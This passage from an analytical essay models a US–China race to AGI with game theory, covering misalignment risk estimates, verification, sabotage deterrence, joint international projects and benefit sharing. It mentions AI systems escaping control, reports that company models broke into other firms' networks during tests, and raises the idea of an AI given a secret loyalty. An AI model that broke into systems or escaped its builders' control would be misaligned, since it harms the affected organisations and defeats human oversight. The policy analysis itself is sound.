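The last row assumes that China's system would also have a 10% chance of escaping control. To change this government's mind, safety researchers would have to more than double its estimate of the risk, or diplomats would have to more than halve its estimate of the chance that China will build AGI.

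The 20% is partly a guess about what Chinese officials think of the United States. If they reason the same way with the same numbers, both states build and each confirms the other's fear. Both would have held back if each had thought the other less than 10% likely to build.

### When the two governments disagree about the danger

So far both countries have used the same c. Abraham and colleagues also assume this, and they name differing perceptions as a limitation of their model. Suppose one country puts c at 10 and the other at 1. The second thinks the speed gain of 2 outweighs the danger, so it races whatever the first does. If the first knows this, it races too, despite its higher estimate of the danger, because by that estimate racing gives it −4 and holding back alone gives it −6.

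Now suppose the sceptical government privately raises its estimate to 10. If the other government still thinks its rival is 90% likely to be a sceptic, it can be at most 10% confident that the rival will hold back. It needs to be 20% confident, so it races. The converted government expects this and races too. Both now believe in the danger and would prefer a mutual slowdown, but neither can count on the other to see things the same way. Restraint requires what game theorists call common knowledge, in which each side believes in the risk, knows that the other does, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

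Even slight uncertainty about c can make mutual restraint much harder. Suppose each government makes its own slightly inaccurate estimate of c. A government whose estimate is just above 2 needs to be almost certain that its rival will hold back, but there is about an even chance that the rival's estimate is lower than its own, perhaps below 2, so it races. A government with a slightly higher estimate can predict this, so it races too. The same reasoning applies to higher and higher estimates until they reach 4, where an even chance of the rival's restraint is enough. Mutual restraint is therefore possible whenever c is above 2 if the governments have common knowledge of c, but otherwise c may have to be above 4.

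Rivals' decisions also depend on what they believe the winner would gain, as the political scientist Karl Mueller argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Even if AGI could never disarm a nuclear power, a government that feared its rival was about to gain this ability might attack first. An American president who calls the danger a hoax in September and accepts "guardrails" in November leaves Chinese officials to guess which view will guide his decisions.

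### What could convince both sides?

Official warnings are a poor way to create common knowledge. Even a state that intends to race gains from its rival's restraint, so it wants its rival to think AGI is dangerous. Experiments that both sides can repeat are more convincing. If American and Chinese laboratories both found that a standard control method failed on their largest models, neither government would have to rely on the other's warnings. A secret result is much less useful, since it can alarm one government without revealing what the other believes.

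Progress on safety can leave both countries worse off. Suppose new methods reduce c from 3 to 1. At 3, mutual restraint is stable and gives each country 6. At 1, racing is no longer dangerous enough to deter either country, so both race and end up with 5. Reducing c to zero would restore the lost payoff. Since partial progress could encourage a race, this is a reason to combine shared safety research with an agreement on speed.

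Two essays in the collection disagree about whether a faster race would help. Sarah Kreps expects the greatest danger during a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. She thinks a faster and more transparent race could give governments a shared understanding of the risks sooner. Miles Brundage replies that competition is already making developers cut corners, and that the consequences grow as AI improves. Kreps's argument depends on transparency, but states in a close race have strong reasons to keep secrets.

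#### Would a warning accident be enough?

A serious accident short of catastrophe could quickly create common knowledge, because each government would know that the other had seen it. Several events in 2026 were candidates. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) describes how OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during routine tests. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives" (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Members of Congress proposed an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems.

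In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan doubts that accidents alone will slow a race, since the cost of ruin doesn't affect the choice of a state whose rival is about to deploy. But his formulas imply that an accident could lead a state to hold back if it is unsure whether its rival will deploy. In the earlier example with a prize of 50 and a ruin cost of 100, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 32% likely to do so. If an accident doubles the estimated cost of ruin, that threshold falls to 14%.

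Tan adds that an accident could even speed up the race, because a higher estimate of the damage raises the saviour premium of any state that thinks its own project is safer. Accidents at American companies might convince Chinese officials that China would be the more careful developer, while American officials might think their companies had learned from them. A military may also see a system that can break into a corporation's network as a valuable weapon.

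Tan makes an exception for accidents that lead governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers deposit money that would be forfeited for deploying an uncertified system. In his formula, if the leader stood to lose an extra 50 when control failed, the prize needed to make deploying first worthwhile would rise from 2 to 52. Tan admits that a deposit large enough to remove the whole incentive to deploy too early would be impossible, because it would have to be twice the loss from ruin. No ordinary court could collect a penalty from a superpower, so each government would have to put its deposit beyond its own reach in advance.

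The kind of accident matters too. Biddle also relays a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military prepared to intercept the ship by force. People supervised the model's use and never lost control of it. The episode is good evidence that hasty use of AI could start a war, which is one part of c, but it gives either government little evidence about whether a superintelligence would obey its builders.

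### How good must verification be?

Inspections can raise trust without changing anyone's payoffs. The American government in the example sees a 20% chance that China is building, and that estimate has to fall below 10% for it to hold back. Suppose China agrees to stop, and inspectors would uncover a secret project 56% of the time without ever raising a false alarm. If they find nothing, the estimate falls to just under 10%. At 80% detection, it falls to about 5%. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification could be "far from perfect" and still make cooperation possible. In a prisoner's dilemma, detection would also have to lead to a penalty, because a state gains by cheating even when it is sure that its rival is honest.

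Inspectors may see too much as well as too little. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy. Inspections thorough enough to verify compliance would therefore expose military and commercial secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems identifiable, for instance by giving them distinct hardware.

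Katzke and Futerman accept this objection for AI in general but not for superintelligence. They expect a superintelligence project to need the largest data centres, which rivals can observe from outside, and they suggest keeping those centres separate from military computing so that inspections reveal less. They acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. A company may also use one data centre both to serve customers and to develop its next model, in which case inspectors would have to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

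### Restraint over many rounds

Governments can change their pace over time, so Abraham and colleagues also model the race as a series of rounds. In each round, both countries choose a pace. If AGI arrives, the game ends with the usual payoffs. With probability w, the round passes without AGI and the countries earn interim returns from the AI they already have: YR each if both hold back, YP each if both race, and YT for a country that races alone.

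If each country chooses one pace and keeps to it, mutual restraint is stable when

w(YR − YT) > (1 − w)(g − c)

The left-hand side is the advantage of restraint if AGI doesn't arrive in this round, and the right-hand side is the net gain from racing alone if it does. Suppose g is 2, c is 1 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. The one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma, but restraint is stable here if it yields at least 0.11 more per round than racing alone, perhaps because it preserves trade or prevents damaging accidents.

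Interim returns can also make restraint much harder. If racing alone earns 0.5 more per round, c has to exceed 6.5 instead of 2. A race with interim returns seems closer to the present situation, since better models already bring in customers and have military uses. A government that would hold back from AGI if only the final prize were at stake might still race for the next few years' profits.

Countries can do better if they respond to each other. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger" strategy, in which both countries hold back until one races, and then both race permanently. If interim returns are equal, restraint is stable when c is greater than (1 − w)g. In the example, c only needs to exceed 0.2, because cheating helps only if AGI arrives before the rival responds.

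The response has to be quick. If the rival takes k rounds to notice and respond, the condition becomes c > (1 − w^k)g, which gives these thresholds for g = 2:

| Rounds before the rival responds | c must exceed, if AGI has a 10% chance per round | c must exceed, if AGI has a 50% chance per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Never | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Restraint is hardest to maintain when AGI is close, because even brief cheating might then win the race. Tan similarly expects monitoring to calm the early years of a race but to provoke a "breakout" by the lagging state near the end. If both countries expect an agreement to collapse in the last round, they also have less reason to keep it earlier. This problem mostly disappears if c is above 2 and interim returns are equal, since mutual restraint is then stable even in the last round. But mutual racing remains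 a bad equilibrium, because if both countries begin by racing, neither has a reason to stop unilaterally.

### Would the threat of sabotage work better than trust?

A state that can't trust its rival could try to stop it. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper published in June, Root (2026) models the United States and China in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding repeated play, pre-emptive strikes or "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs makes the competition worse. Abraham and colleagues reach a different result for repeated play, so repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation. Root finds that cumulative dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create the conditions for cooperation.

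Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of sabotage to create stability. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals disrupt the project before it succeeds. They might begin with covert interference in training runs and, if that failed, move on to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. They would have reason to act because a superintelligence would endanger them whether the state that built it kept control of it or lost it.

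This plan is attractive because it could restrain a government that doesn't believe in misalignment. Such a government only has to believe that its project will fail. But under the RAND payoffs, failure may not be enough to deter it. With c at 1, a country gets 7 from racing alone and 6 from mutual restraint. If sabotage only returned both countries to their mutual-restraint payoffs, the racer would get 6 if sabotaged and 7 if not, so it might as well try. If sabotage also did the racer damage worth 3, a chance above 25% that the sabotage would succeed would deter it.

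Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND similarly objected that a state which halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat of attack would be useful even against a state that raced anyway. The state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also think few states would race at all costs if they expected strong resistance.

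Critics also doubt that a state could carry out the threat. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither superpower could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI projects easy to disrupt, because data centres are so large and hot that they are hard to hide underground, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. Both could be right, since delaying a project for months with a cyberattack is much easier than destroying a country's whole AI industry. But delays deter less than destruction, and the attacks would have to continue for as long as the rival kept trying.

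For the threat to work, a state must also know when to act. Hendrycks and colleagues propose to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. David Abecassis objects that this might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a response. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have it taking months or years, and that states could agree on earlier limits. They add that a threat can work without a precise red line, as American threats of nuclear retaliation for devastating cyberattacks appear to. This comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice a cyberattack that blacked out a country, while a rival would have to infer from limited intelligence that a laboratory had automated its research.

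Mazarr fears that rivals would watch each other so anxiously that they would end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He notes that peace in the Cold War came from both sides' ability to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM depends on striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems work differently, but think any race to superintelligence would tempt rivals to strike, with or without their proposals. They want states to reduce this danger by discussing red lines, agreeing on steps of escalation and introducing verification. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly argues that stability depends on each side being able to see enough of the other's projects and sabotage them if necessary. States relying on the threat of sabotage would therefore need less trust than they would under a treaty, but much of the same information.

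Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, which would make a sudden defeat unlikely. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while keeping up with each other's progress and making their societies harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over winning the race or restricting progress. In the RAND model, a country that could withstand its rival's AI would lose less by finishing second. If resilience raised B from −10 back to 2, the trust needed at c = 10 would fall from 50% to 20%. Such resilience offers much less protection if a superintelligence escapes control.

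Hardening AI projects against attack could also undermine deterrence by sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who see some promise in MAIM, warn that it would become dangerously unstable if AI projects grew resistant to cyberattacks and other covert interference. Mazarr wants states to disperse, conceal and harden their AI infrastructure so that nobody can disable it with a first strike. A rival that still felt threatened by such a project might be able to stop it only with missiles.

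## Does the risk keep members inside a joint project?

Rivals that trust each other enough to hold back could also build AGI together. Each would give up the chance of winning alone in return for a share of the result. But members can leave, and the one most likely to succeed alone has the strongest reason to leave. Whether fear of losing control of the AGI keeps that member in depends on how much safer the joint project is than its own would be.

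### What the members would share

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single secure facility with a monopoly on advanced AI. Its members would ban all other training runs above a certain amount of computing power and limit chip purchases by countries that stayed out. The consortium would first build models about as capable as existing ones but provably safe, then move on to more capable ones. If it couldn't prove a model safe, it would stop. The first benefits for members would probably be scientific discoveries such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to share. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree to this.

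Forethought, a research organisation, proposes a more detailed and less equal plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and eight other founders, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would be reserved for countries that stop training frontier models, whether or not they join. Later members, possibly including China, could buy the rest. Countries that kept training frontier models without permission would get no share and lose all AI-related trade. The United States could settle most questions alone, but major ones, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders.

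The plan's model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built a global satellite communications system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats it as proof that countries can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology. But Intelsat is a better precedent for sharing profits than for sharing power, because a satellite network could not escape its owners' control or help one of them dominate the rest.

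### When is it better to stay?

A simple comparison shows what a member has to weigh. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and none of the proposals contains it.

Suppose a member gets a share k of the prize V if it stays and the project keeps control. If it leaves, it beats the project with probability w. Otherwise the project wins and the leaver gets nothing. The project's system escapes control with probability pJ and the member's own system with probability pS. Only the first system matters, and if it escapes, every country loses D. The payoffs are:

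Stay: k(1 − pJ)V − pJ·D

Leave: w[(1 − pS)V − pS·D] − (1 − w)pJ·D

Staying is at least as good when

D·w·(pS − pJ) ≥ V[w(1 − pS) − k(1 − pJ)]

The right-hand side is the member's expected gain in prize from leaving. The left-hand side is the extra expected loss from ruin, which arises only if the leaver wins, because otherwise the project's system comes first anyway.

Let V be 1, the member's share 20%, its chance of winning alone 50%, the project's risk 5% and the solo risk 20%. Leaving raises the member's expected prize from 0.19 to 0.40 and the chance of ruin by 7.5 percentage points. It is therefore a losing bet once D exceeds 2.8. The table changes one number at a time:

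| Change to the example | Leaving is a losing bet once D exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8 |
| The member's share is 40% | 0.3 |
| Its chance of winning alone is 80% | 3.8 |
| The solo risk is 10% | 10.4 |
| The solo risk is 5%, the same as the project's | No D is enough |

In the last row, as in Tan's model, the loss from ruin cancels out and only the difference in risk matters. Even if both systems had a 50% chance of ruining everyone, this member would do better by leaving. With D at 9, the ratio used in many of the earlier examples, staying is better only if the solo system is at least 5.7 percentage points more likely to ruin everyone than the joint one.

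If a member's chance of winning alone is below about 24%, leaving wouldn't raise its expected prize, so it has reason to stay even without fear of ruin. Most of the countries in Forethought's plan are probably in this position, but the United States may not be. If it had an even chance of winning alone, its 52% share would be enough to keep it in, however bad ruin would be. If its chance were 90%, it would stay only if D, the harm from ruin, exceeded 1.7.

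That calculation is too favourable to the project. Equity is a claim on profits, but V also includes dominance, which the project exists to prevent. If dominance makes up half of V, a 52% share of the profits is worth only 26% of V, and the threshold at a 90% chance rises to 3.5.

### Would a joint project be safer?

Katzke and Futerman argue that competition draws effort away from control research, which is a reason to expect pS to exceed pJ. A joint project with most of the world's chips and researchers would have no close rival, so it could pause to test its systems. Forethought sees great value in pauses of even a few months. Members could also pool their safety research instead of duplicating it.

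But a joint project could bring AGI sooner, as Forethought accepts. It wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, so that the project gets far enough ahead to pause later. The extra speed makes the project safer only if it does pause. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that if Western governments merge their projects to beat China, slowing down at the crucial moment may become politically harder, even with a longer lead. China might also respond by merging its own projects and hurrying.

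Bureaucracy adds safety when it delays a deployment by months, but the same delay to a shutdown could be disastrous. Forethought's plan rightly makes deployment harder than shutdown, since deployment needs a large majority but the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres.

Pooling everything in one project may also hinder safety research. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central group, and suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as an alternative. Forethought adds that competing companies have some reason to examine each other's systems and publish safety work, and that a merger would remove this incentive.

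More members also mean more places where secrets could leak, which could make safety research dangerous. In an example from Hausenloy and colleagues, the consortium might learn to get the same abilities from smaller and more predictable models, but anyone who obtained the method could apply it to the largest models and make them far more capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) finds that the danger of cooperating depends heavily on the area of research. Hausenloy and colleagues would let many countries join the ban but only a few take part in the most advanced work. It is unclear whether one project would be harder to steal from than several. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but thieves would try harder.

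A project can also hold together without making the world much safer. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) calls on "AI bridge powers" to pool their computing power, talent and data. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%, so each bridge power would have little chance of winning alone and therefore little reason to leave the project. But if the two superpowers kept racing, the project would add a third competitor.

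Forethought's 2024 note concludes that it is very unclear whether merging Western projects would be good or bad, with a tentative guess that it would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power. There is a stronger case that a project that also included China would reduce misalignment risk, because it would remove the most important outside rival, although its members would trust each other less.

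Members would also have to know roughly what pJ is. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a monitoring team, separate from the people who manage the risks, estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage of development. Each government would estimate pS for itself, without such a team. A government convinced that it would be safer alone might put pS below pJ, and then a larger D would give it more reason to leave the project.

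### If one exit restarts the race

The calculations so far assume that the project stays as careful after a member leaves as it was before, but it might start to hurry. If its risk rose to 20%, the same as the leaver's, leaving would add 15 percentage points of risk whoever won. In the main example, the value of D at which leaving becomes a losing bet would halve, from 2.8 to 1.4.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model this kind of collapse. They consider an agreement between two blocs, backed by devices inside AI chips that can prove how someone has used the chips or block forbidden uses. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. If one side breaks it, both race. Winning is worth U, while losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. If p is the chance of catastrophe and q the defector's chance of winning the race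 when there is no catastrophe, staying is better when

U(1 − p)q < 1

If the value of winning (U) is 1.5 and the misalignment risk (p) is 10%, a state should stay in the joint project unless its chance of winning alone is above 74%. If U is 2, that threshold falls to 56%. Aarne and Petrie say that a high enough risk makes the agreement stable whatever a defector's chance of winning. They put that risk at 1/U, which is 67% when U is 1.5, but their inequality gives 1 − 1/U, which is 33%.

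They acknowledge that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe is a major simplification, and they think that valuing defeat more highly could make defection more tempting. But one could just as well leave defeat at 0 and lower the value of catastrophe, which would make defection less tempting. If catastrophe is worth −9, with U still at 1.5 and p at 10%, even a state certain to beat its rival would expect only 0.45 from leaving, compared with 1 from staying.

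How much a defector gains depends on how the agreement works. If the chips only report violations, the other side can respond as soon as it detects one, which keeps q close to one half. If the chips enforce the rules themselves, a state that secretly found a way around the restrictions could race while its rivals' chips still obeyed them, and q could be much higher. But under the reporting version, each side keeps many unrestricted chips that it could turn to forbidden work overnight. The resulting race could be exceptionally dangerous, which is a good reason not to start it but would also make a miscalculation much worse.

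A member that leaves a joint project may also take shared work with it. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, imagines a consortium whose core members continually share the weights of their models, the learned numbers that make a model work. A member caught breaking the rules would lose access to the shared weights within 72 hours. This penalty is serious early on, when the member would miss years of shared progress, but weak close to AGI, when it could keep copies of the latest models and would only have to complete the remaining work. The sharing that makes membership valuable therefore also raises w.

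Forethought's answer is to encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody can use them unless two-thirds of the founders agree. It would also put half of the data centres outside the United States. If these measures cut America's chance of winning alone from 90% to 50%, its 52% share would again be enough to keep it in the project, provided that share was worth 52% of V. The measures might fail, though. A determined host government that controlled the buildings might be able to disable the kill switches, and Forethought proposes the encryption only "if technically feasible".

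Aarne and Petrie note that all such calculations are also limited because a state that left with a commanding lead could slow down to reduce its own risk. Its solo project might then be nearly as safe as the joint one, so fear of ruin would do little to keep it in the joint project.

### How much would the loser need?

States could also keep separate projects and agree that the winner will pay the loser. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan calculates how large the payment must be to close the "suicide region", the range of prizes for which states race even though each would be better off if nobody deployed. As before, p is the chance of losing control, I the leader's investment and f the loser's share of the prize. The share has to be at least

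f = pD / (I + 2pD)

With p at 50% and I at 1, the formula gives:

| Cost of ruin to each state (D) | Share the loser needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 45.5% |
| 100 | 49.5% |
| 1,000 | 49.95% |

The follower's share approaches one half because the advantage of deploying first is (1 − p)(1 − 2f)V − I. At an equal split, the leader gains nothing over the follower and still pays for the investment, so no prize is large enough to make a state hurry. If the follower's share is any smaller, a large enough prize will make a state hurry. When ruin would be worse, the prize must be larger before deployment is worth the risk, and the split must be closer to equal to keep both states waiting until the prize is that large. With D at 100 and a share of 49.5%, neither state would deploy first for a prize below 202, which is also the prize at which deployment begins to benefit the two states taken together.

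Tan's formulas also imply that a generous but unequal split can widen the suicide region. With no sharing, the region covers prizes from 2 to 102. If the loser gets 40%, it covers prizes from 10 to 170. The upper limit rises because the leader keeps less of the prize, so the prize must be larger before deployment is worthwhile in itself. But sharing also makes racing much less tempting. For a prize of 50, the advantage of deploying first over letting the rival deploy falls from 24 to 4.

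### Would the winner pay?

The winner would have to share only after it has won, when the loser may have no way to enforce the promise. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse, so the promise is least believable in the races where it is most needed. If both states think there is a 20% chance that the winner will keep everything, a promised half is worth only 40% of the prize, which in the example still leaves a large suicide region.

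*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* calls the position of weaker countries a "Vassal's Wager", in which they ally with a superpower and hope it will respect their sovereignty once it wins. They also have little control over whether the superpower's system stays safe.

One way around the problem is for the leader to share knowledge early. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This deal is modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, under which countries that renounce nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. A leader that promised money could stop paying once the laggard was too far behind to compete. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to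 keep its promise.

When the rewards for being first are high, this bargain works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is far behind can't credibly threaten to resume racing, while one that is nearly level presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up. It may also be hard to find discoveries that are valuable to a rival but don't help it build AGI.

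A joint project could go further and build the sharing of benefits into the AI itself. Forethought's draft treaty would give members a say over the AI's goals, including a rule that it must not be loyal to any single country or person. If that worked, the AI wouldn't help a member that tried to keep all the benefits. Members only have to keep the promise to share if the AI stays under control, because otherwise there is nothing to share. But members would have to check that nobody had given the AI a secret loyalty, and Forethought warns that such a loyalty would be harder to detect in a single project, where fewer independent experts could expose it.

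### Would a penalty hold a state back?

Tan's other remedy is the deposit that a state would forfeit for deploying an uncertified system. An independent custodian would hold the money, and the state would lose it on deployment, whether or not harm followed, because nobody could collect compensation after the end of civilisation.

Tan's figure for the deposit, twice D, would make a state as cautious as someone who cared equally about both countries. In his formula, the state loses the deposit only if control fails, although he describes the state as losing it either way. If the state were certain to lose it, a deposit of 2pD would be enough. With p at 50% and D at 100, the deposit would be 100 instead of 200, but 100 is still one state's entire loss from ruin.

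Tan therefore expects deposits to work best against accidents that countries would survive. He also warns that a government might treat the forfeit as a reasonable price for total dominance. Deposits are much more practical when the prize is shared. If the winner took all of a prize of 50, a deposit of 48, charged only on failure, would cancel the advantage of deploying first. If the loser got 40% of the prize, a deposit of 8 would be enough.

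Between superpowers, the harder problem is finding a custodian that neither can overrule. Members of a joint project could use the project's own assets as security instead of money. Under Forethought's plan, an American government that walked out would risk losing the half of the data centres located abroad, its access to the encrypted weights and its supply of chipmaking equipment from the other founders. The other members could impose these losses without a court, before the leaver had finished its own system.
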